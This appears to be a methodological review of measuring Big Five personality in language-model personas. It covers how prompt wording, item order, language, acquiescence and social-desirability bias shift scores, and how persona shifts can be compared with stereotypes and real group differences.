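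A typical rewording replaces "Worry about things" with "Stress over issues". When each item was presented alone, rewording moved the answers by 14% of the scale on average, and reordering the options moved them by 21%. Answers moved by less than 2% across repeated runs with no change, so randomness explains little of these shifts.

These are differences on single items, and a trait score is the average of 24 items. Movements in opposite directions cancel out, so the trait scores can't have moved further on average than the items did, and they probably moved less. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Sandhan and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Huang and colleagues found personality scores largely robust to changes in the prompt.

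### One added sentence

A persona prompt normally adds a few words or a sentence and leaves the answer format unchanged. The closest test of that kind of edit is in *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, by Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024). They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B a 120-item IPIP inventory with and without the line "Answer as if you were a person". The line was originally meant to prevent refusals, because some models replied that an AI could not rate itself. Each model answered at three temperatures, five times per condition.

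The added sentence had little effect. Averaged over traits and temperatures, it moved GPT-4's scores by 0.05 points (about 1% of the scale), Llama 2's by 0.14 and Mixtral's by 0.16 (about 4% each). The largest single change was in Mixtral's openness score, which fell from 3.75 to 3.42 (8% of the scale) at the lowest temperature.

In Llama 2 and Mixtral, the sentence raised neuroticism and extraversion and lowered openness at every temperature. Sensitivity to wording alone would not obviously produce the same pattern in two models from different companies. "A person" adds meaning to the prompt, which makes the sentence closer to a control persona than to a paraphrase. Both models may have learned that people are a little more anxious and outgoing, and less open, than the assistant they otherwise portray.

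### Item order and earlier answers

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, tested how the order of questionnaire items affects scores. They gave 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, both answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The models answered the items in 250 random orders at a temperature of 0. Earlier answers stayed visible, because order can't matter when each item is presented separately. In another experiment, the team gave the models 100 paraphrases of each item.

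Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for single items across the orderings. The researchers warn that size may improve steadiness less than it appears to, because larger models also gave more extreme, flattering answers, and an answer near the end of the scale has little room to vary.

A standard deviation of 0.3 on single items implies a smaller one for most trait scores, which average about nine items each. A trait score's standard deviation would be roughly 0.1 if the items moved independently, and 0.3 if they all moved together. Two random orderings would then typically differ by 0.1 to 0.35 points, or about 3% to 8% of the scale.

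Paraphrasing made answers significantly more variable than reordering alone in the four models above 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, for instance by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before. The instability therefore can't come only from asking models about human feelings.

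Reasoning before answering made the models less consistent. This held for versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models in the study. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model builds a different justification on each run, which leads to a different answer. They ran these tests at a temperature of 0.6, which allows more randomness than the setting in their other experiments, but they used the same temperature with and without reasoning.

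Personas also changed how much the answers varied. Answers varied less when the persona was a teacher or a Buddhist monk than when it was a plain assistant, and more when it was a person with schizophrenia. An antisocial persona changed the scores a great deal but made no significant difference to their spread. Because a persona can affect both the average score and the variation around it, a comparison based on a single ordering could confuse the two.

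Sandhan and colleagues gave four of their models the items in three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits in a fixed sequence. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

A further experiment suggests why. The four models normally chose the neutral option for only two or three of the 120 items. The team then falsified the conversation so that the model appeared to have chosen it for every earlier item. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. The last two models were continuing the pattern of earlier answers almost regardless of what the next item said. In such a model, one unusual early answer could affect all the later ones, so the order of the items would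 matter.

Keeping earlier answers visible usually made the seven models more consistent, as the right-hand column of the table above shows. It also changed their personality scores, most of all in the two GPT models, which were the least sensitive to order. A researcher who looked only at consistency might mistake this change in scores for a better measurement.

In experiments by Tosato and colleagues, keeping earlier answers in the context made models above 50 billion parameters steadier but made smaller models vary much more. Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement with the study by Sandhan's team. Sandhan's team kept the items in the same order across the runs it compared, so the model had a similar record to follow each time. Tosato's team varied the wording of the whole questionnaire over many more runs.

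### The language of the questionnaire

Translation changes every word of the prompt while aiming to preserve its meaning. A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* tested its effect on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. Researchers at China's University of Science and Technology gave each chatbot the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 in English and Chinese, 30 times per language, according to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. Le Chat also answered in French.

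ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.74 on openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese. The 0.71-point gap is 18% of the scale, or close to one standard deviation of human scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese than in English.

If the Chinese version simply contained milder or stronger statements, or if Chinese text evoked one stereotype of Chinese people that all models share, both models' scores should have moved in the same direction. Instead, they moved in opposite directions. Different training data could explain this, and *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes that models trained mostly on Chinese text may reflect that culture's preferences. But an arbitrary effect of language could also move two models' scores in opposite directions, so this result can't show which explanation is right.

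Other work has found no uniform language effect either. Ferreira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's Eysenck scores differed significantly between six languages, but without a clear pattern. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* compared English and Japanese dialogues that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated for personality. Gemini rated emotional small talk as more neurotic in English, but other conditions did not show the same difference. The language may have affected Gemini's ratings as well as the model that wrote the dialogues.

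When Niszczota and colleagues tested GPT-4, switching the questionnaire from English to Korean moved scores by an average of 4.6% of the scale, compared with 3.5% for switching the persona's nationality.

Comparing scores across languages doesn't isolate the effect of wording, though. Niszczota's team points out that adapting an inventory to another culture can create differences that have nothing to do with personality. A question in Korean is also an identity cue, because it suggests that the person answering is Korean. Psychologists have found that bilingual people show somewhat different personalities in different languages, which they call cultural frame switching.

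UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, a university research summary, describes a similar pattern in ChatGPT, whose personality scores changed with the language. The scores also changed when the researchers used only English and varied the English-speaking country, which they interpret as the model adopting national stereotypes. Since the language was constant, this change must have come from the country named or from sensitivity to a change in the prompt's wording.

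### The wording of the persona

The researcher also has to decide how to introduce the persona. Lutz and colleagues crossed their three role formats ("You are", "Think of" and an interview) with their three ways of indicating a group. They applied the nine combinations to 15 groups defined by ethnicity and gender, and wrote two phrasings of each. They asked five open models to write self-descriptions and social media biographies.

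The measure of stereotyping was the number of "marked words", which appear significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group (white people for ethnicity, men for gender). Typical examples were "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-white groups. Not every marked word is a stereotype, but a high count means the model wrote about a group in a distinctive and repetitive way.

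By this count, names and the interview format produced the least stereotyped texts. They also spread the marked words more evenly across the groups, as measured by the standard deviation of the counts. Using a name instead of a plain label lowered the standard deviation by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model, and using the interview instead of "You are" lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0. Replacing "You are" with "Think of" changed it by less than one word in every model. Switching to the alternative phrasing changed it by less than one word in four of the five models and by 1.0 in the fifth. Neither of these wording changes had a statistically significant effect.

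Rephrasing the same type of prompt had little effect on the disparities between groups, but changing how the prompt indicated the group had a large effect. This suggests that only some kinds of edits to a persona prompt change the disparities much.

The prompt format could change the language of the replies, even though all the prompts were in English. For Hispanic personas with plain labels, Gemma 3 27B wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions in another language after "You are", 69.5% after "Think of", and none with the interview format. For the other groups, it replied only in English under all three formats, so the effect of the format depended on the identity. A study that used only one format would have reported either a strong stereotype or none.

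Fewer stereotypes don't necessarily mean a better portrayal when a prompt uses a name instead of a group label, because the name is a weaker signal of the group. The models sometimes attributed surnames common among Black Americans to residents of France, and a model that doesn't identify the group is less likely to stereotype it.

The study's nearest equivalent to a personality inventory was a set of 100 multiple-choice opinion questions. The team measured the distance between the models' answers and those of the corresponding American groups. For OLMo 2 7B, which came closest to the human answers, the average distance was 0.14 with "You are" and a plain label, and 0.12 with the interview and the same label. Random answers scored 0.25. The format therefore made only a modest difference when the answer options were fixed.

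### Wording and identity on one scale

The table below compares these effects with the identity effects from the previous section, both as shares of the scale. Each figure is an average over the five traits unless noted. The figure for item order is an estimate based on the spread of single answers.

| Change | Models | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the persona | GPT-4 | 3.5% |
| Gender of the persona (neuroticism only) | GPT-4o | 10% to 20% |
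| Adding "Answer as if you were a person" | GPT-4 | 1% |
| Adding "Answer as if you were a person" | Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | 4% |
| Order of the items | Open models above 400 billion parameters | about 3% to 8% |
| Language of the questionnaire | GPT-4 | 4.6% |
| Language of the questionnaire (openness only) | ChatGPT-4o | 18% |
| Reversing the list of options | ChatGPT, Llama 2 | 7% to 14% |
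| Switching to another study's prompt | ChatGPT, Llama 2 | 18% to 29% |
| Rewording the instruction (single items) | Seven models of 2022 to 2024 | 12% to 26% |

For the reasons given above, the last three rows reflect changes in answers more than in traits, and correct scoring and averaging would shrink them. Even so, changing the format can plausibly move a score several times as far as changing the persona's nationality. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the difference between an American persona's score in one paper and a South Korean persona's score in another to nationality. Even within one paper, a score from a single prompt is weak evidence of where a persona stands on the scale.

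The persona shift is better compared with the effect of another small edit to the prompt than with the large format effects, because replacing "the United States" with "South Korea" leaves the instruction and the answer options unchanged. For GPT-4, the edit "Answer as if you were a person" moved no trait by more than 3% of the scale at any temperature. With the English questionnaire, the nationality label moved extraversion by 9.5% and openness by 3.9%, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability by between 0.9% and 2.4%.

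By this standard, the extraversion shift is too large to dismiss as an effect of wording, the openness shift is borderline, and the other three are no larger than the shifts a sentence can produce without naming any group. The comparison is rough because it relies on a single added sentence and the two studies used different inventories, one with 24 items per trait and the other with two. Other small edits might move GPT-4's scores further.

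Using the same template for every persona also removes much of the problem. If the lettered options raise every persona's extraversion by half a point, the difference between an American and a South Korean persona stays the same. The wording changes that difference only when it affects one persona more than the other, as the interview format did for Hispanic personas in Gemma 3. On a smaller scale, GPT-4's nationality gap in agreeableness reversed when the questionnaire's language changed. Finding out how often this happens requires testing every identity under every template.

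## Response bias: agreeing with items whatever they say

A shared template doesn't help when the persona changes how readily the model agrees with statements. As in the 50-item IPIP example, part of that change ends up in the score whenever a scale has unequal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Researchers can use the reverse-keyed items to work out how large that part is.

### Separating the trait from the bias

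Meyer and colleagues describe a single answer with this equation:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who tends to agree and negative for one who tends to disagree. Since k multiplies the trait but not the bias, a higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

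Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Setting k to +1 and then to −1 gives the expected averages of the raw answers, before anyone flips the reverse-keyed ones:

forward mean F = θ + b

reverse mean R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

F − R = 2θ − 2m, so θ = m + (F − R)/2

F + R = 2m + 2b, so b = (F + R)/2 − m

The trait estimate is therefore the midpoint plus half the difference between the two means, and the bias estimate is the average of the two means minus the midpoint. Respondent A, the outgoing one in the scoring example near the start, averaged 4.5 on the forward items and 1.5 on the reverse ones, so A has a trait estimate of 4.5 and a bias estimate of 0. Respondent B answered 4 to everything and has a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 1.

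### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 models as one respondent and compared them with 20,993 people who had taken the same 300-item IPIP inventory. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families, tested in April 2026. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0.

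The main test is the correlation across respondents between the forward mean, F, and the reverse mean, R. It is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R. It is positive if they differ mostly in how readily they agree, because F and R then rise together.

| Trait | All 56 models | Without the five that gave one answer throughout | People |
|---|---|---|---|
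| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlation also gives the share of the differences that comes from bias. Under the model, the covariance of F and R is the variance of b minus the variance of θ, and the variance of each mean is the sum of those two variances. The correlation r is the covariance divided by that sum, so the bias share is (1 + r)/2. For extraversion in language models, that is (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 90%. Across the five traits, the share is 81% to 90% in language models and 9% to 16% in people.

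These percentages are shares of the differences between respondents, so they don't mean that 90% of a model's extraversion score is bias. The models clustered near the middle of the trait scale, and when respondents barely differ in a trait, even a moderate bias accounts for most of the variation in their scores.

More capable models had less bias, but size made little difference. Among the open models, the size of the bias correlated weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25), and the correlation was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

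Some models were also biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against the obvious explanation, that training models to please users makes them say yes, since that should have biased them all towards agreement.

A high Cronbach's alpha does not rule out this bias. The team added 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking and found that the models' answers looked less consistent on instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95 across 29 instruments, against −0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero.

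Meyer and colleagues studied differences between models in their default state, without personas, so the figure of 81% to 90% does not directly measure how much of a persona shift is bias.

### Applying the equation to personas

The algebra also applies to personas if θ and b stand for the trait and bias that one model shows under one prompt. Meyer and colleagues did not test this application of the equation.

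Let p be the share of reverse-keyed items on a scale. Scoring turns the reverse mean R into 2m − R, which equals θ − b. The score is therefore

(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

and the persona shift is

score shift = Δθ + (1 − 2p)Δb

where Δ means the value with the persona prompt minus the value with the comparison prompt. Take a scale with a midpoint of 3 on which one item in five is reverse-keyed, so that p = 0.2:

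| | Comparison prompt | Persona prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 3.8 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| Reverse mean (raw) | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| Score | 3.76 | 3.90 | +0.14 |
| Trait estimate | 3.7 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Bias estimate | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

The score rises by 0.14 although the trait estimate falls by 0.1, because the persona also made the model agree more with everything, which added 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 points. Anyone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the persona raised the trait.

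How much a change in response bias affects a score depends on the factor 1 − 2p. On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, the factor is 1 and the whole change goes into the score. On the 300-item inventory, 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so at most a fifth of the change goes into the score. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item for each trait, which makes the factor 0, so a uniform change in agreement can't explain why GPT-4's extraversion score fell when Niszczota's team told it to be South Korean.

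It is less clear how much identity descriptors change b in practice. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) computed an "agree bias" that equals 2b in the notation used here. Without personas, b was about 0.3 in GPT-4 and 0.75 in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The average among a million people was close to 0, and GPT-4's b was higher than that of 89% of them.

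Sühr and colleagues then had the three models fill in a 60-item inventory under 100 personas made of short self-descriptions, such as "I love to hike". If personas differ in a trait, answers to its forward and reverse items should move in opposite directions from one persona to the next. The team found this pattern only to a limited extent in GPT-4 and did not find it in the other two models.

Newer models seem less prone to this bias. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer questionnaires on work and organisational change as real Lithuanian employees, using profiles that gave gender, age, education, position and other details. In all 31 models that they retested on a panel of 30 profiles, raw answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they do in people. By the logic of Meyer's test, this means that the trait affected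 the answers more than the bias did.

This is consistent with the positive correlations between models. Bias may differ between models but stay much the same across profiles within each model, and a constant bias cancels out when personas are compared. However, the profiles were much more detailed than a label such as "a woman", and they included the employee's own ratings of recent changes at work. A bare label might change the trait less, so any change in bias would make up a larger share of the shift in scores.

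Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the models' overall agreement with that of the employees. The models agreed slightly more, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average, with a range from −0.54 (Claude Sonnet 5) to +1.26 (Nova 2 Lite). These figures measure the bias under full profiles, not how much any one label changes it. Measuring that change requires the raw forward and reverse means separately for each persona, which published trait scores don't include.

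### Where the estimates go wrong

The equation assumes that the model understands the reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model has a trait level of 4 and no bias but reads negated statements as if they were positive. Its forward and reverse means are both 4, though the reverse mean should be 2. The formulas then give a trait of 3 and a bias of 1, wrongly attributing the reading error to a tendency to agree.

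*Probable but Not Valid*, the October 2026 follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of the scale instead of text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, averaged 3.86 on the reverse-keyed item "I usually resist new ideas", against 1.86 for the employees. But it agreed with forward-keyed items slightly less than humans did, so it was not agreeing with everything. In four other decision models, almost all of the apparent bias also came from the reverse-keyed items.

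The follow-up also covers 47 ordinary text-generating models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Their median bias was again small, at +0.21 human standard deviations, but two larger differences nearly cancel in that figure. In the same units, the typical model was 1.20 below the employees on forward-keyed items and 1.40 above them on reverse-keyed ones. These models distinguished less sharply than people between a statement and its opposite, which is a different fault from agreeing with both.

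Either misreading or a preference for the middle of the scale could cause this. The median model chose the midpoint for 38% of its answers, compared with 21% for the employees. Meyer's equation has no term for that preference, so the preference shows up as a change in the trait. For example, if a persona makes a model more cautious, and its mean on forward items drops from 4.0 to 3.5 while its mean on reverse items rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the trait estimate falls by half a point and the bias estimate stays at 0.

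Misread negations do not seem to explain the main result of Meyer and colleagues. When they dropped the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, the correlations in the models changed by −0.03 to +0.08.

### Agreement varies with the task and the language

A model's response bias depends on what it is answering, so a single correction for each model may not be enough. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory. It was stable across the parts of one questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and behavioral tasks.

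*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for agreement bias on questions unrelated to personality. Five models (two from the Llama 3 family, Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o) answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. Another version asked whether the model agreed that the clause was valid. A model biased toward agreeing would answer "yes" to the second version more often than it chose "Valid" in the first.

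In English, all five models said "yes" when asked whether they agreed less often than they chose the first option with the neutral prompt. GPT-4o's count fell from 2,129 to 1,417. In German its count rose from 132 to 234, and in Polish from 1,499 to 1,955. The other models showed no consistent pattern in those two languages. The texts and tasks also differed between languages, so it isn't possible to say whether they or the language changed the answers.

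Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The evidence that they do so when "no" signals agreement is questionable. It comes from a prompt asking whether the model disagreed that the clause was valid, where "no" means "Valid". Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option, "Void", when the question was worded neutrally. But all five models answered "no" less often than they chose "Valid", the equivalent answer, under the neutral wording. This looks more like a tendency to reject the statement however the question is worded. On either reading, the models did not show the human habit of agreeing.

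In persona research, a bias estimate from an English inventory may be wrong for the Korean version. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that switching their questionnaires from Lithuanian to English changed the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two identical runs. They did not separate positively keyed from reverse-keyed items when measuring that change, so it could reflect the trait, the bias or both.

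### Social desirability

Reverse-keyed items do not correct for a preference for answers that make a good impression, because that preference depends on the content of the item. A respondent who wants to look calm agrees with "Remain calm under pressure" and disagrees with "Get stressed out easily". The forward and reverse means move apart, as they would for someone who really is calm. If desirability adds s to the trait, F becomes θ + s + b and R becomes 2m − θ − s + b, so the trait estimate rises by s and the bias estimate doesn't change.

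Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured this preference by varying how many items of a 100-item inventory they gave a model at once. When GPT-4 was given 20 items instead of one, its openness score rose from 3.31 to 4.09 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Scores on all five traits moved towards the desirable end, by an average of 0.82 points or 1.20 human standard deviations. Going from one item to ten shifted scores by 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

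Their explanation is that the models recognize a personality test and respond as if someone were judging them. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five items, even when it saw only one item. This helps rule out other ways that seeing many items together could change the answers.

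Salecha and colleagues also rewrote the inventory in two versions, one with only forward-keyed items and one with only reverse-keyed items. Scores shifted by 0.76 points on the first and 0.37 on the second. A uniform change in agreement would raise one shift and lower the other by the same amount, so their average, about 0.57 points, is a rough estimate of the part that isn't due to agreement. It is rough because scores on the standard inventory, which mixes the two keys, shifted by 0.81 points. If the effects of agreement and desirability simply added up, that figure should lie between the other two. The rewritten reverse-keyed items contained negations, which may have changed more than the key.

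The effect also appears when a model answers as someone else. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 to answer as "a random member of the public". In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers described a healthier person when all the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score, for example, fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21. However, the same model's answers to a drinking questionnaire indicated more alcohol use when all the items appeared together.

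O'Malley cautions that some of the high anxiety and depression scores may reflect a default choice rather than a description of an anxious person, because the models answered at or slightly above the middle of the scale when they saw the items one at a time. Every item on those two questionnaires names a symptom, so a general drop in agreement would also lower the scores. Such a drop would not readily explain the results on the lifestyle questionnaire, where higher scores are healthier and all four models' scores rose by 8 to 14 points out of 100.

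If a model shifts two personas' scores equally towards the desirable end, the shift cancels out when the personas are compared. The comparison is distorted if one persona's scores shift more than the other's. For example, GPT-4's South Korean personas exceeded the human averages by more than its American personas did, which narrowed the gap between the two groups of personas. When a persona moves all five traits towards the desirable end, or all five away from it, the label may have changed the general impression rather than any particular trait. This pattern isn't conclusive, because a stereotype may itself be flattering or hostile on every trait.

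One remedy is to have the model compare statements instead of rating its agreement with each one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built an inventory of 30 pairs of statements about different traits that are almost equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The model chooses which statement fits better and rates by how much. It can't endorse both, which makes it harder for a tendency to agree or to give desirable answers to affect the scores, although a preference for the left or right option still could.

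Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answered as 50 personas, with each persona's Big Five levels described in the prompt. They answered as each persona twice, once honestly and once after being told to make a very good impression. With ordinary ratings, scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction, but only 4 of those shifts remained significant with the matched pairs.

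That contrast probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Okada and colleagues divided each average shift by its variation between personas, so noisier scores produce a smaller effect even if the average shift is the same. The paired format gave them 30 answers instead of 60. It also recovered the personas' intended traits less accurately, though for most models the correlation with the target stayed at 0.50 or higher. Identity descriptors often shift scores by only a few percent of the scale, so for them the lost accuracy could matter as much as the bias that the paired format removes.

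## Comparing the shifts with stereotypes and with real group differences

Removing response bias from a persona shift leaves a change in the trait estimate but doesn't show what caused it. People who hold a stereotype expect a group to be higher on some traits, lower on others and no different on the rest, so if a model has learned the stereotype, its scores should shift in the same pattern. Checking this requires data on people as well as on models.

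### Three profiles

The comparison uses three lists of differences, or profiles, with one entry per trait. For a Canadian and an American persona they would be:

- the persona shift, which is the model's score as a Canadian minus its score as an American
- the stereotype, which is how people rate the typical Canadian minus how they rate the typical American
- the measured difference, which is the average score of real Canadians minus that of real Americans

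Correlating the persona shift with the stereotype and with the measured difference, across traits, has four possible outcomes.

| Matches the stereotype | Matches the measured difference | Likely source of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A stereotype |
| No | Yes | Real tendencies that the model picked up from text |
| Yes | Yes | Either of these |
| No | No | Wording, response bias or an association that people don't share |

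Shifts that match both the stereotype and the real group difference are hard to interpret. If a model's shifts reproduced the stereotype perfectly, they would correlate with the measured difference exactly as well as the stereotype does. When the stereotype is accurate, the shifts will therefore resemble the real difference even if the model has learned only the stereotype.

A partial correlation can help. Writing S for the persona shift, T for the stereotype and M for the measured difference, the match between S and M after allowing for T is:

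(r_SM − r_ST × r_TM) / √((1 − r_ST²)(1 − r_TM²))

Suppose a persona shift correlates at 0.80 with the stereotype and 0.60 with the measured difference, and the stereotype correlates at 0.67 with the measured difference. Controlling for the stereotype, the correlation between the shift and the measured difference falls to 0.14, so nearly all of the apparent match with real people could have come through the stereotype. But estimates like this are unstable when the stereotype and the measured difference are closely related. Studying groups whose stereotypes are wrong is much better, because a model can't match the measured difference there by copying what people believe.

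### National character

Nationality provides many such groups. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 five-point scales, such as one from "anxious, nervous, worrying" to "at ease, calm, relaxed". Each scale corresponded to a facet, one of the narrower traits that make up the Big Five, with six facets per trait. Two raters from the same culture agreed only weakly (a median correlation of 0.17), but averages over about 81 raters per culture were highly reliable (0.94), so people in each culture did share a view of its typical member.

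That picture barely matched the personalities of individual members. The team compared it with ratings of 11,479 people in 47 cultures by others who knew them well. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is like an ordinary correlation but also falls when one profile is higher overall than the other. It ranged from −0.57 for England to 0.40 for Poland, with a median of 0.00, and was significantly positive in only four cultures. When the team used self-reports from 25,732 people in 30 cultures instead, the median was −0.02.

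Beliefs about the typical member of each culture also differed more between cultures than ratings of real people did. Raters placed the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness, while the largest gap between any two cultures in the ratings of real people was 8 points. Both scales have a standard deviation of 10, but on the belief scale that is the spread of raters' judgments rather than of people's scores, so the comparison is rough.

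The measured averages cannot be mostly error, since average self-reports and average ratings by others correlated significantly across cultures on most facets, and related cultures such as Germany and Austria had similar profiles. However, translation, a habit of agreeing and unfamiliarity with rating scales can all distort comparisons between countries, as Terracciano and colleagues acknowledge.

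Canada and the United States make a particularly good test case. According to the review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, Canadians' stereotype of themselves is virtually the opposite of Americans' stereotype of themselves, but ratings of individual Canadians and Americans by people who knew them did not differ. The same holds for northern and southern Italians. A model that had learned only real personality differences should give a Canadian and an American persona nearly the same scores.

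*National character stereotypes mirror language use* compared Canadian and American tweets and found that the way each nation writes resembles the stereotype of it. A model could therefore learn something like the stereotype of Canadians from the tone of their posts, even if its training text contained no explicit claims about them. The three-profile comparison would still detect the stereotype but couldn't show whether it came from such claims or from the way Canadians write.

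### Gender, and why facets matter

Gender stereotypes are much more accurate. Löckenhoff, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Gender Stereotypes of Personality*, had 3,323 people in 26 nations rate either typical men or typical women on the same 30 scales. Across the scales, the perceived gender differences correlated at 0.47 with differences in self-reports and 0.67 with differences in ratings by others. Self-reports and ratings by others correlated at only 0.78, so 1.00 was not a realistic target. The perceived differences weren't exaggerated, averaging 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 in self-reports and 0.17 in ratings by others.

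Age stereotypes fall somewhere in between. *Stereotypes of age differences in personality traits* reports that shared beliefs about age groups match the pattern of measured age differences on most facets but tend to exaggerate their size.

Score shifts from a gender persona that match the measured differences are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a stereotype. But people's beliefs about gender differences disagree with the measurements on some facets, and the shifts on those facets can still help show which of the two the model is reproducing. The table shows differences as women minus men, in standard deviations.

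| Facet | Stereotype | Self-reports | Ratings by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to ideas | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Impulsiveness | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Angry hostility | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Order | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Openness to aesthetics | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Openness to ideas is the most useful facet for separating stereotypes from real differences, because people believe that women score higher, while both kinds of measurement show that men do. Openness to aesthetics does not help separate them. A study that reported only the five broad traits would average the two facets together and lose this contrast. Averaging also hides differences within extraversion. People see women as warmer (0.25) and less assertive (−0.16), and these beliefs largely cancel out, leaving a believed difference of 0.06 on the whole trait.

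Using 30 facets instead of five traits also makes the correlation more trustworthy. A correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant with 30 facets, compared with 0.88 with five traits. In the gender data, the stereotype's correlations with self-reports and with ratings by others are 0.43 and 0.44 across the five traits, and neither is significant. Across the facets, they are 0.47 and 0.67, and both are significant. Facets of the same trait tend to be correlated, so they aren't 30 independent measurements, but they provide far more information than five traits do.

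Researchers making this comparison should also watch which way they score neuroticism. Reversing it to emotional stability changes no fact about anyone, but it raises the five-trait correlation between gender stereotypes and self-reports from 0.43 to 0.91, and the facet correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. This happens because an ordinary correlation measures each difference from the average of the profile, and reversing a trait moves that average. Measuring from zero instead avoids the problem:

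Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x and y are the two differences for each facet. This gives 0.68 for the facets whichever way neuroticism runs. Zero is also the natural reference point, since it means that the groups do not differ.

### Whether inaccurate stereotypes can match real differences

Niszczota and colleagues relied on this research on national character when they argued that inaccurate stereotypes could not have helped GPT-4 match the human differences. They also cited *Stereotype accuracy*, a 2016 review by Lee Jussim and colleagues. In that review, correlations between national stereotypes and measured Big Five scores exceeded 0.30 in 43% of seven cases from representative samples and 17% of 141 cases from convenience samples.

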